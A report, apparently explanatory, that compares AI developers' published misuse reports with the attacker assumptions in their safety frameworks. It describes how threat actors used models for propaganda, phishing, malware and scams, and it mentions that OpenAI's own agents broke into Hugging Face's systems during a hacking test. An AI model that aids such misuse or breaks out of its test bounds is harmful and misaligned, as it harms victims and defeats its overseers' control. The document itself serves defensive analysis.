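# What AI developers' misuse reports show about novice and expert attackers

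## How AI developers find and report misuse of their models

Companies that build large AI models let almost anyone with an account use them, and some people use them to do harm. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) all forbid uses such as hacking, fraud and covert propaganda, and they have investigators who look for people breaking these rules and ban them. The companies also publish some of their findings, OpenAI since 2024 and the other two since 2025. These publications are misuse reports, though the companies often call them threat intelligence reports. A threat actor is a person or group that uses, or tries to use, a system to do harm.

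The same companies publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which model abilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each would require. These policies assume the attacker is a novice who becomes dangerous with a model's help, or an expert who can do more with it. Misuse reports describe the attackers that companies have found. How much the reports can show about the assumed attackers depends on how investigators reach their findings. One fairly small propaganda case shows most of the steps in an investigation.

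### One case from start to finish

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. OpenAI classed the activity as a covert influence operation, a deceptive attempt by people who hide their identities to sway public opinion or politics.

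The investigation began with some AI-generated social media posts. OpenAI did not explain what drew its attention to them, presumably because that would help others avoid detection. In other cases the possible signals are easier to see, and some come from inside the product. Developers run classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or block dangerous requests and answers, and a model's refusals can also show that an account should be reviewed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-sponsored group whose requests triggered Gemini's safety responses. The group had also pasted in a script containing the address of its own control server, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

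Developers also get leads from outside their companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a set of Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups already known to the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one account's registration email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. OpenAI did not make clear whether the firms' work prompted its investigation or only confirmed its findings.

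A flag alone usually doesn't show whether a request is misuse, because threat actors ask for many of the same things as other users, such as translations, help with a website, or code fixes. OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone" where only the context separates abuse from ordinary work, and its investigators look for patterns of behavior instead of judging single exchanges.

The operators in the Burke case wrote their prompts in Russian, asked ChatGPT for comments written mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. One operator also produced German-language posts for a Telegram channel that routinely attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian-language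 summaries of the channels' activity.

The investigators then followed the posts to the institute's own website. Of the 36 articles they checked there, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition." *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colors. The article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic original.

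Investigators next try to judge who is behind the accounts, a step called attribution. OpenAI concluded that these accounts "very likely" originated in Russia but named no agency or company. It also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. Such hedging is common. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a set of accounts that used Korean, showed activity consistent with East Asian time zones, and overlapped with research by the security firm Trellix. All of this evidence fit North Korea, but OpenAI declined to make the attribution itself. Anthropic gives each actor a numbered label beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group." Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes where public reporting tied a label to a known group, such as the Russian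 espionage group Midnight Blizzard.

OpenAI banned the Burke accounts. A ban takes the company little effort, but a persistent actor can often recover from it. The October 2025 report's case study "Recidivist Influence Activity" describes a Russian operation that had come back. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes middleman software and automated sign-ups that supply threat actors with a stream of anonymous premium accounts. The companies therefore also change their products. Google's analysts pass what they learn to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which uses it to strengthen the classifiers and to make Gemini refuse similar requests.

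Investigators also share their evidence, since other companies usually hold the rest. They pass on indicators, which are traces such as web domains or file signatures that let others recognize the same actor. OpenAI mentioned no sharing in the Burke case. In October 2026 it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian operation. It had given information on both to the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Public reports can also help other companies recognize an actor. One by Anthropic allowed OpenAI to connect an influence operation on Claude with an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before.

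The last decision is whether to publish. OpenAI's investigators were examining the Burke website by July 17, 2026, and OpenAI published its post on August 25. The operation had not achieved much. Typical posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI thought the case was worth reporting because of the operation's infrastructure, which included a plausible institute with borrowed experts and its own "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. Two days after the post, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the case for a general audience in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, with the use of real researchers' names in the headline.

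Anthropic also selects cases for novelty. It told readers that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel activity it found. Readers therefore cannot assume that the cases in a misuse report are representative of misuse overall.

### What each company can see

OpenAI and Anthropic start an investigation with the prompts, the model's answers and the account details, but they cannot see what a user does with an answer elsewhere. For example, ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts for the Burke Institute but none of the articles or country reports on its website. An investigator who had looked only at the chat logs would have seen requests for cheerful comments about a think tank.

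OpenAI often says what it could not see or confirm. In October 2025 it described a Russian-speaking developer of malware, or malicious software, who had collected harmless-looking pieces of code from ChatGPT and then probably assembled them elsewhere. The company could not independently verify anything the developer did off its platform. The Chinese-language operators had asked ChatGPT how they might automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead. In the Russian operation of October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, so OpenAI mostly read their claims of success and seldom saw them making the campaign material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that actors may use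 different models for different parts of a job.

How much of an attack the developer can see depends on how the attacker uses the model. If someone asks a chatbot for a script and runs it elsewhere, the developer doesn't see what the script does. Other attackers use orchestration, in which a person sets goals and directs AI agents that carry out many linked steps. The agents may run commands on a victim's systems and sort the stolen files, and each step passes through the developer's model. Anthropic found direct execution or orchestration by AI in most of its 2026 hacking cases, which is probably why it could count targeted organizations and stolen records in some detail. A few of its statements still rely on the attackers' word, such as one group's claim that it could control electric vehicle charging at the homes of an energy company's customers.

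Google has logs of this kind for Gemini, as well as evidence from its subsidiary Mandiant, which organizations call in to investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of these investigations in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group combines Mandiant's work with Gemini data and its own research, which includes reading advertisements for illicit AI tools on underground forums.

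This lets Google describe attacks that did not involve its own model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a criminal group had a working attack on a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and has not fixed. Google did not believe the group had used Gemini, but it had high confidence that some AI model had helped, because the code contained many tutorial-style comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. In November 2025, Google's analysts had also reported on malware from APT28, a Russian state hacking group. The malware sent requests to Qwen, an open model from China, through the hosting platform Hugging Face.

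The drawback of this wider view is that Google often has to reconstruct the AI's role from what attackers leave behind. Investigators at a victim's site find scripts and server records, but another developer has the conversation that produced the scripts, or no developer does if the attacker ran an open model on private hardware. Sometimes the evidence is unusually good. According to CyberInsider, Google's analysts found an exposed attack server in 2026 whose folders still held instruction and memory files for the attacker's AI agents. More often, the evidence is closer to that in the zero-day case, where Google inferred the use of AI from coding style.

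### The three series

OpenAI began in February 2024 with a report on state-affiliated actors, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. It published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) in May 2024. It then moved to long collections of cases, publishing *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) in February 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) in June, the October report already described, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February 2026.

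After that, OpenAI turned to shorter posts on one or two operations. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts, likely from China, that posted against data center construction and American tariffs. Some belonged to a network that was probably also spreading false claims about ChatGPT, which would make OpenAI a target as well as the investigator. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered OpenAI's action in August against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. OpenAI's *Security* page also lists a September 30 post on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

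Google has published its reports about once a quarter since November 2025. One came out in February 2026, between the two described above. After the May edition, Google published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in September and November 2026. The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, comes from the November edition's lead story.

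Anthropic publishes least often. Its next report after November 2025 came ten months later, when the oldest case in it, from December 2025, was already nine months old. AI models change a good deal in that time. All the misuse in the later report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one distillation case involving the more capable Fable and Mythos classes.

| Date | Developer | Subject |
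|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI | State-affiliated threat actors |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Covert influence operations |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Influence and hacking operations |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Collected cases, including an apparent surveillance operation |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Ten cases: influence operations, hacking, a scam, fraudulent job-seeking |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Seven case studies, three of them on hacking |
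| February 2026 | OpenAI | Scams and influence operations |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Two China-linked influence campaigns |
| August 2026 | TechRadar, on OpenAI | Scam operation in Cambodia |
| August 25, 2026 | OpenAI | The Burke Institute |
| September 30, 2026 | OpenAI | A model-distillation campaign |
| October 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Russian and Iranian "false front" operations |
| January 2025 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, the first in Google's series |
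| November 5, 2025 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Malware that queries AI models while it runs |
| February 12, 2026 | Google | Early interest in AI agents; illicit AI services |
| May 11, 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | A zero-day attack probably developed with AI |
| September 8, 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Agents that scan targets and harvest passwords |
| November 16, 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | An attack that Google calls fully automated |
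| March 2025 | Anthropic | First report in Anthropic's series |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Second report |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Autonomous attacks by a suspected state-sponsored group |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Seven areas of harm, December 2025 to August 2026 |

### Evidence about an actor's skill

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes each hacking case under the headings actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. These sections cover the language of the prompts, the actor's likely country or affiliation, the tasks, the requests the model refused, and OpenAI's response. The report has no heading for the actor's skill, which comes up only in passing, when other details reveal it.

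OpenAI, for instance, considered the Chinese-language operators "technically competent but unsophisticated." They had discussed the finer points of encrypting their traffic but then protected it with one simple, unchanging key. The Russian-speaking malware developer was harder to classify. Many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, while others automated routine tasks such as generating passwords in bulk. Anthropic described a French-speaking criminal who ran a large automated search for stolen credentials across ten rented servers but left the address of one server exposed. Perhaps skill simply varies from task to task, and a single label such as "expert" would not fit any of these three cases very well.

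The case studies lack information about attackers' backgrounds. OpenAI's accounts of the Russian-speaking and Korean-speaking operators include nothing about their training, employment or earlier work, and chat logs may well not contain these details. Affiliation tends to be used as a substitute, since a link to a state intelligence service suggests trained staff. Anthropic's investigators now warn against assuming that a sophisticated operation has a sophisticated actor behind it, because AI can supply the sophistication.

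The closest thing to a measurement is uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with an AI model than without it. Anthropic frames uplift as additional harm and looks at speed, scale and depth. Uplift is a productivity gain if it makes work the actor could already do faster, cheaper or larger in scale, and a novel capability if it lets the actor do something they couldn't do before. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about what the actor could do beforehand, and that information is usually missing.

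The companies do not always use the word "novel" in this sense. When Google Threat Intelligence Group contrasted productivity gains with "novel AI-enabled malware" in November 2025, it meant a technique new to the world. OpenAI instead compares its models with public sources. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the Russian-speaking developer capabilities they could not have got from publicly available resources. Suppose someone who has never written malware gets a model to assemble a working program from textbook methods. OpenAI could correctly make its usual finding about that person, because the methods were already public, even though the person can now do something that was out of reach a week earlier.

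## The novice and the expert in developers' safety frameworks

Developers had people like this in mind when they wrote their safety frameworks, though in the frameworks the task beyond their ability is usually making a weapon, not malware. A threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To define one, a developer usually has to imagine an attacker using the model, called the postulated actor. The novice tier covers thresholds that a model reaches if it lets someone with only basic relevant training cause severe harm. The expert tier covers thresholds that a model reaches if it takes specialists or state teams beyond what they can already do. The companies don't sort their thresholds this way, and the hacking thresholds fit neither tier very well.

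OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, is the oldest of the three policies in force. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on April 17, 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI may soon replace its framework. The company promised in August 2026 to "evolve" it, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but posted no replacement on its *Safety* page between October 7 and November 9. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in places such as California and the European Union.

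All three policies concern harm on a scale that misuse reports rarely approach. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because persuasion did not fit that definition, and it now handles propaganda through usage rules and misuse investigations. A case like the Burke Institute is therefore not evidence for or against any of OpenAI's thresholds. Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, as Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), although it still labels that threshold exploratory.

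### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's framework has two levels of concern. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent." In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means help they would not otherwise have had, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background," which excludes members of the public with no laboratory experience.

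Anthropic describes much the same novice, an individual or group with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)," but requires that novice to get further than OpenAI does. The model must significantly help them create or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and also deploy it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy applied the same description to nuclear and radiological weapons.

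Neither company specifies how many novices the model would have to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that the High threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. If, for example, a million people had the necessary background, the model would make 100 of them capable of producing a weapon on the first reading and all of them on the second. Very few people want such a weapon, so on the first reading investigators might never meet a capable novice who also meant harm.

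Google DeepMind sorts attackers by resources instead of training. A model reaches the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds to expected harm "at severe scale," compared with a world without generative AI. A biologist with a doctorate and a rented garage would count as low-resourced under this wording but would not be a novice for OpenAI or Anthropic. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model could reach the threshold by making attacks more frequent, more likely to succeed or more deadly.

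Google added a lower level in April 2026, in the fourth version of the policy since May 2024, according to the dates in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It covers the risk of attacks by the same low- to medium-resourced actors that would cause "significant but not severe" harm. Flynn and colleagues said the purpose was to spot less extreme risks sooner. Of all the weapons thresholds, this is probably the closest to what a misuse investigator might come across.

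Companies differ more in how they describe the expert. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector," such as a new pathogen as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones. OpenAI doesn't specify the expert's field, funding or colleagues. A model can also reach the level by completing the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat through connected laboratory equipment, without human intervention, in which case the attacker's skill hardly matters.

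Anthropic's description is by far the most detailed. Its threshold for novel weapons assumes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programs. The team lacks a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise," so that the team could design and use a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

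The two companies are therefore worried about different people. OpenAI's expert already has the knowledge and uses the model to go beyond it. Anthropic's team is skilled but falls short, and the model supplies the one kind of expertise it lacks. In that sense, the team is a kind of novice at the highest level of the field. Anthropic's view of this actor has also changed. In March 2025 it added a threshold about "moderately resourced state programs," and in May 2026 it revised the one for novel weapons to track its threat model better. It says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for attackers, but the policy gives no example. Google has no separate threshold for well-funded weapons programs.

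### Hacking

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, even though it has published several cases in which AI agents did much of an attacker's work. Google DeepMind has one, which a model reaches when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to increase expected harm at severe scale. The definition doesn't specify who the attacker is, and the note beside it mentions well-resourced state actors only because they might want to steal such a model.

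At OpenAI's High level, the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations." It might do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. This mostly describes a productivity gain, and OpenAI describes the associated risk as more attacks of existing kinds. More generally, the company tracks a danger only if people could not have brought it about with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost." A model can meet this test by making attacks faster or larger in scale, without anyone learning a new skill. If a misuse report describes only faster and cheaper hacking, that is therefore no reassurance that the model is below the High threshold, and may even be evidence that it has reached it.

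The wording has a gap in the other direction. The critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that AI could hugely increase what human hackers achieve well before it automates their work. A skilled group that used a model as an assistant at every step might do great damage without meeting the definition, though the word "including" before the automation clause gives OpenAI some room to read the definition more broadly.

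A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and develop working zero-day attacks of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out entirely new attack strategies against well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal." Neither condition depends on the user's skill. If a model needs only a goal, a novice and an expert would get similar results from it, so the Critical level, which sounds like the expert tier, is also the most extreme version of the novice tier.

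OpenAI had to apply this definition in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level, but it seems to have assessed Astra under the 2025 text, whose two conditions it repeated almost word for word.

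The evidence for the decision was about the model rather than its users. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary account full control of the operating system.

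None of the results in OpenAI's post compares a skilled user with an unskilled one. OpenAI also qualified its description of the level with the phrase "with the right tools and access," and someone has to provide both. Experts set up the expert tests. A beginner might have done the same with a single sentence, or might have given up while configuring the software. This difference doesn't matter under the definition, but it determines how many people could use the model this way.

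In discussing safeguards, OpenAI divides the danger into misuse by "malicious actors" and unauthorized acts by the model itself. It doesn't say how skilled the malicious actors are, but it does separate users by trust. The published test scores reflect a special level of access called Daybreak Blue, not ordinary access, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get more refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that try to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

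### The assumptions side by side

The table covers the thresholds themselves and the notes and risk descriptions attached to them. "Unstated" marks an attribute on which they are silent.

| Threshold | Skill | Resources | Intent | Access to the model | Baseline without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Basic relevant technical background | Unstated | Terrorism by non-state actors | Full ability, with almost no refusals | Tools of 2021 |
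| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Expert, or no human needed | Unstated | Unstated | As above | 2021, as an example for all categories |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Unstated | Unstated | Malicious hacking; motive unstated | As above | 2021, as an example for all categories |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Unstated; a goal is enough | Unstated, apart from tools for the model | Attacks on military, industrial or OpenAI systems; motive unstated | As above | 2021, as an example for all categories |
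| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Basic technical background | Individual or group; money unstated | To deploy a weapon; motive unstated | An account, or a stolen model | Unstated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist | Millions of dollars | To deploy a weapon; motive unstated | An account, or a stolen model | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, chemical to nuclear, both levels | Unstated | Low to medium | To cause harm; motive unstated | A released or stolen model | No generative AI |
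| Google DeepMind, cyber | Unstated | Unstated | To cause harm; motive unstated | A released or stolen model | No generative AI |

The frameworks give the least detail about attackers' intent. An extortionist wants to be paid, and a spy usually wants to go unnoticed. Neither has much use for a catastrophe, but the hacking thresholds would apply to them as readily as to someone who wants one. The frameworks also leave out persistence, although an attacker who gives up after the third refusal poses a different problem from one who keeps opening accounts for a year.

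OpenAI's entry under access describes how it tests models. Its evaluations aim to approximate the most that the imagined adversary could get out of the model, so testers use a version that rarely refuses, the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. This is cautious, but it assumes a novice who has basic training in biology yet can use an AI model as well as the most skilled users.

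The baselines matter most for reading misuse reports. OpenAI's investigators compare ChatGPT's help with public resources, which now include free AI models that anyone can download, while the frameworks' baselines are 2021, 2023 or a world without generative AI. If ChatGPT gave a criminal help that a free model would have given just as well, an investigator could reasonably report no new capability, but the same help could be substantial uplift by the standard of the High threshold. Under their frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider rival models at a later stage, when they decide how strong their safeguards need to be.

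### Revising the attacker

Nuclear security has an older version of this exercise, called the design basis threat. It describes the attackers that a nuclear site must withstand, including their number, training, weapons and vehicles, and how much help they have from an insider. Governments draw it up from intelligence about real groups, keep the details secret and review it periodically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, and it made its description more demanding after September 11, 2001. None of the AI companies quite promises to update its assumptions about attackers in this way when it catches real ones. Google DeepMind comes closest, with a review at least once a year that can change the thresholds and a stated aim of learning from incidents. But the sources it lists for the review do not specifically include misuse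 findings, and the record of past misuse mainly affects how strong its safeguards must be. Anthropic uses threat intelligence to track ways around its safeguards, and expects its recommendations to change as it learns more about threats. OpenAI regards past deployments as an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

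OpenAI's reservation is fair, since waiting for a first biological attack would be a terrible way to check an assumption. But it means that an absence of cases will not be enough to remove the attacker from the framework. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 because its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. The changes it described concern training, monitoring and containment. In September it also took up the safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk that is used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out guidelines for training runs and for investigating misbehaving models, which are a separate matter from human attackers.

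### What misuse reports would contain if the tiers were realistic

A misuse case can test a threshold only if the model involved had reached it. OpenAI's models were approaching the High level in biology in June 2025. The company released the first model it treated as High in hacking in February 2026, and Astra followed at the Critical level in September. An attacker's failure in 2024 is therefore not evidence against any of these thresholds. The companies also define the thresholds by what a model could do without safeguards, whereas the people in misuse reports mostly used models with safeguards on. A determined attempt that the developer stopped may therefore be the best sign of a realistic attacker.

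The critic of OpenAI's framework expected people to notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse occurred. If that is right, the first signs of each hypothetical attacker in the frameworks should appear in misuse reports well before a catastrophe.

If the novice tier in biology and chemistry describes real attackers, cases should show people with some college science or a technician's training pursuing a weapon over weeks. They would ask about several stages of the work, not just the idea, and get further than their training could explain. Controlled trials can measure how much a model helps, but only real cases can show that such people exist and want that help. Evidence against the tier would include finding that nearly everyone who seriously sought a weapon was a trained specialist, or that novices kept getting stuck at the same practical steps even when the model answered them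 well. A lack of cases would be weak evidence against it, growing stronger with each year that High models are widely used.

If the expert tier is realistic, it would produce fewer cases, and they would be harder to recognize. The team described in Anthropic's framework would have a laboratory, money and good scientists, and would ask narrow questions where it needed a specialist it could not hire. Much of this would look like dual-use research, which could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The expert described in OpenAI's framework would show a command of the field from the first message and use the model on unsolved problems. It would count against both descriptions if known weapons programs used AI only for translation, paperwork and summaries of papers, or if a program with full use of a capable model still looked for a specialist.

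In hacking, OpenAI's High level implies that small groups, whether beginners or veterans, attack many more well-protected organizations than groups their size once could, with agents doing most of the linked steps. Evidence against this would be growth only in attacks on poorly protected victims, or a person still having to help the agents at every difficult point. Google's threshold also requires a rise in serious damage, not just in the number of attempts.

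OpenAI's definition of the Critical level implies the strongest prediction, that attackers of any skill level should be able to name a goal and get a working zero-day or a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. If only experienced hackers could do this, because they knew which targets to choose and when the model had gone wrong, the model would still be dangerous, but OpenAI would have been wrong to leave the expert out of its definition.

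## The case that attackers use AI to do familiar work faster

Most of the people OpenAI's investigators have described fit neither tier. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the people it caught "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and were not getting new means of attack from its models. Google had similarly found in January 2025, in the first report of its series, that hackers and propagandists were becoming more productive with Gemini but not yet gaining novel capabilities. Its analysts thought the models of the time were unlikely on their own to give attackers a breakthrough.

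Doing familiar work faster leaves a person about as skilled as before. A student who can draft emails faster still can't make a pathogen, and a weapons program that can translate documents faster still lacks the specialist it could not hire. If all the help in misuse reports is of this kind, the people caught so far are not the novices and experts that the weapons thresholds describe. OpenAI's High level for hacking differs from those thresholds because a model can reach it by making attacks cheaper or more numerous.

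The argument that attackers use AI to do familiar work faster rests on three premises. The tasks that investigators see are ordinary ones, mainly translation, drafting, research and debugging. The actors had working methods before they had the model. And their results rarely exceed what such groups achieved without AI. The conclusion requires all three premises because most difficult projects consist largely of ordinary tasks, so a translated manual or a repaired script could be exactly what an attacker was missing. Ruling that out requires knowing what the attacker could already do and whether they achieved more with the AI's help.

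### Hackers with established methods

The earliest evidence, now mostly of historical interest, dates from February 2024, when OpenAI and its partner Microsoft disclosed that five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. Two were Chinese, and the others came from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Russian group read up on satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for experts on defense in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text for phishing messages, and one of the Chinese groups translated technical papers. All five got help with simple code. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its best model at the time, added only a little to what hackers could do with public tools that did not use AI. Microsoft had seen no particularly new attack techniques. Security firms already knew these groups well, so there was little doubt that they had broken into networks before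 using AI.

Google's report of January 2025 described similar requests on a larger scale. Among state-backed hackers, Iranian groups used Gemini the most. They researched defense organizations, looked up known software flaws and wrote phishing messages. North Koreans used it to draft cover letters, apparently for a scheme that places the country's IT workers in foreign companies under false names. Google compared the models to the ready-made attack kits that skilled hackers already use, but it added that the models could help less skilled people learn and build tools faster.

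In October 2025 OpenAI described this kind of work in more detail. The Chinese-language operators who overlapped with known hacking groups wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. A typical message was short and formally polite and appeared to come from an academic or a conference organizer. The operators asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone and swap in regional terms, but they left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI thought ChatGPT had made their writing more fluent and locally convincing and had helped them fix failures faster. The Korean-language operators used each account for a different task, such as converting a browser extension from Chrome to Safari. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaigns Trellix had documented.

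Outside research helps to establish what the actors in these cases could do beforehand, but often no comparable research exists. In February 2026 OpenAI described a small set of accounts, likely from China, whose users posed as a consulting firm and drafted emails offering paid work to American state officials and policy analysts. Intelligence services have used this approach for years. But one user, who claimed to be a novice programmer, also asked for simple instructions for installing software that swaps faces on live video. ChatGPT drew its answer from the software's public documentation, so the user received nothing novel by OpenAI's usual standard, though swapping faces on a live call may have been new to that person. The case is minor, since OpenAI found no evidence that any target replied, but it shows how a group using an established method can include someone who is still learning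 a technique.

### Scams

The scams in OpenAI's reports follow a familiar course. Its investigators divide a scam into the "ping," which makes contact, the "zing," which arouses hope, love or panic, and the "sting," which takes the money. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that every scam operation it had banned that year mainly used AI to work faster or on a larger scale. A scam center that was very probably in Myanmar used ChatGPT to write fraudulent material, organize schedules, and assign desks and dormitory places.

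Another operation, probably in Cambodia, sent a text message to a phone that happened to belong to an OpenAI investigator. The message led to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their profits. The scammers had written every part and used AI to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Before AI, they would have needed a translator or several people with good English.

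In a February 2026 case that OpenAI named "Date Bait," scammers in Cambodia automated more of the work. They bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what he was looking for and sent him to the messaging service Telegram. There, human scammers and automated accounts kept up the conversation until a "mentor" persuaded him to pay for a series of tasks. ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also produced daily reports that gave each victim a "kill value," the scammers' estimate of how much they could take in the final payment.

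The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and there are no comparable figures from before the gang used a chatbot. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded. A second Cambodian operation in the report, "False Witness," posed as law firms and the FBI's internet crime center and offered to recover money that people had lost to other scammers. Its workers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. They also used it to make fake bar association cards.

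Organized groups also seem willing to switch between types of scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one Cambodia-based group that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes. A model that can write messages for any of these schemes makes switching easier, though scam centers with enough staff could already do it.

Anthropic's best-known romance scam case, from its August 2025 report, involved a Telegram bot that offered scammers several AI models. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month and advertised Claude for its emotional intelligence. A customer could paste in a message from a victim on a dating app and get back a warm reply in good English. This saves time for a scammer who is fluent in English, but it is harder to call it just a productivity gain for one who could not have written the reply at all.

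### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

Influence operations provide better evidence about results, because investigators can look up how many people saw a post. OpenAI found in its first report on such operations, in May 2024, that its services had not significantly increased any operation's audience. It has since rated most operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI.

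In Category 1, an operation's material stays in one community on one platform. In Category 2, it appears on several platforms without catching on, or reaches several communities on one platform. In Category 3, it reaches several communities on several platforms. In Category 4, mainstream media carry the material, and in Category 5, politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it. Category 6 is for operations that prompt a policy change or other concrete action, or that include a call for violence. A high rating does not mean that the operation changed anyone's mind.

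| Operation and likely origin | OpenAI's report | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
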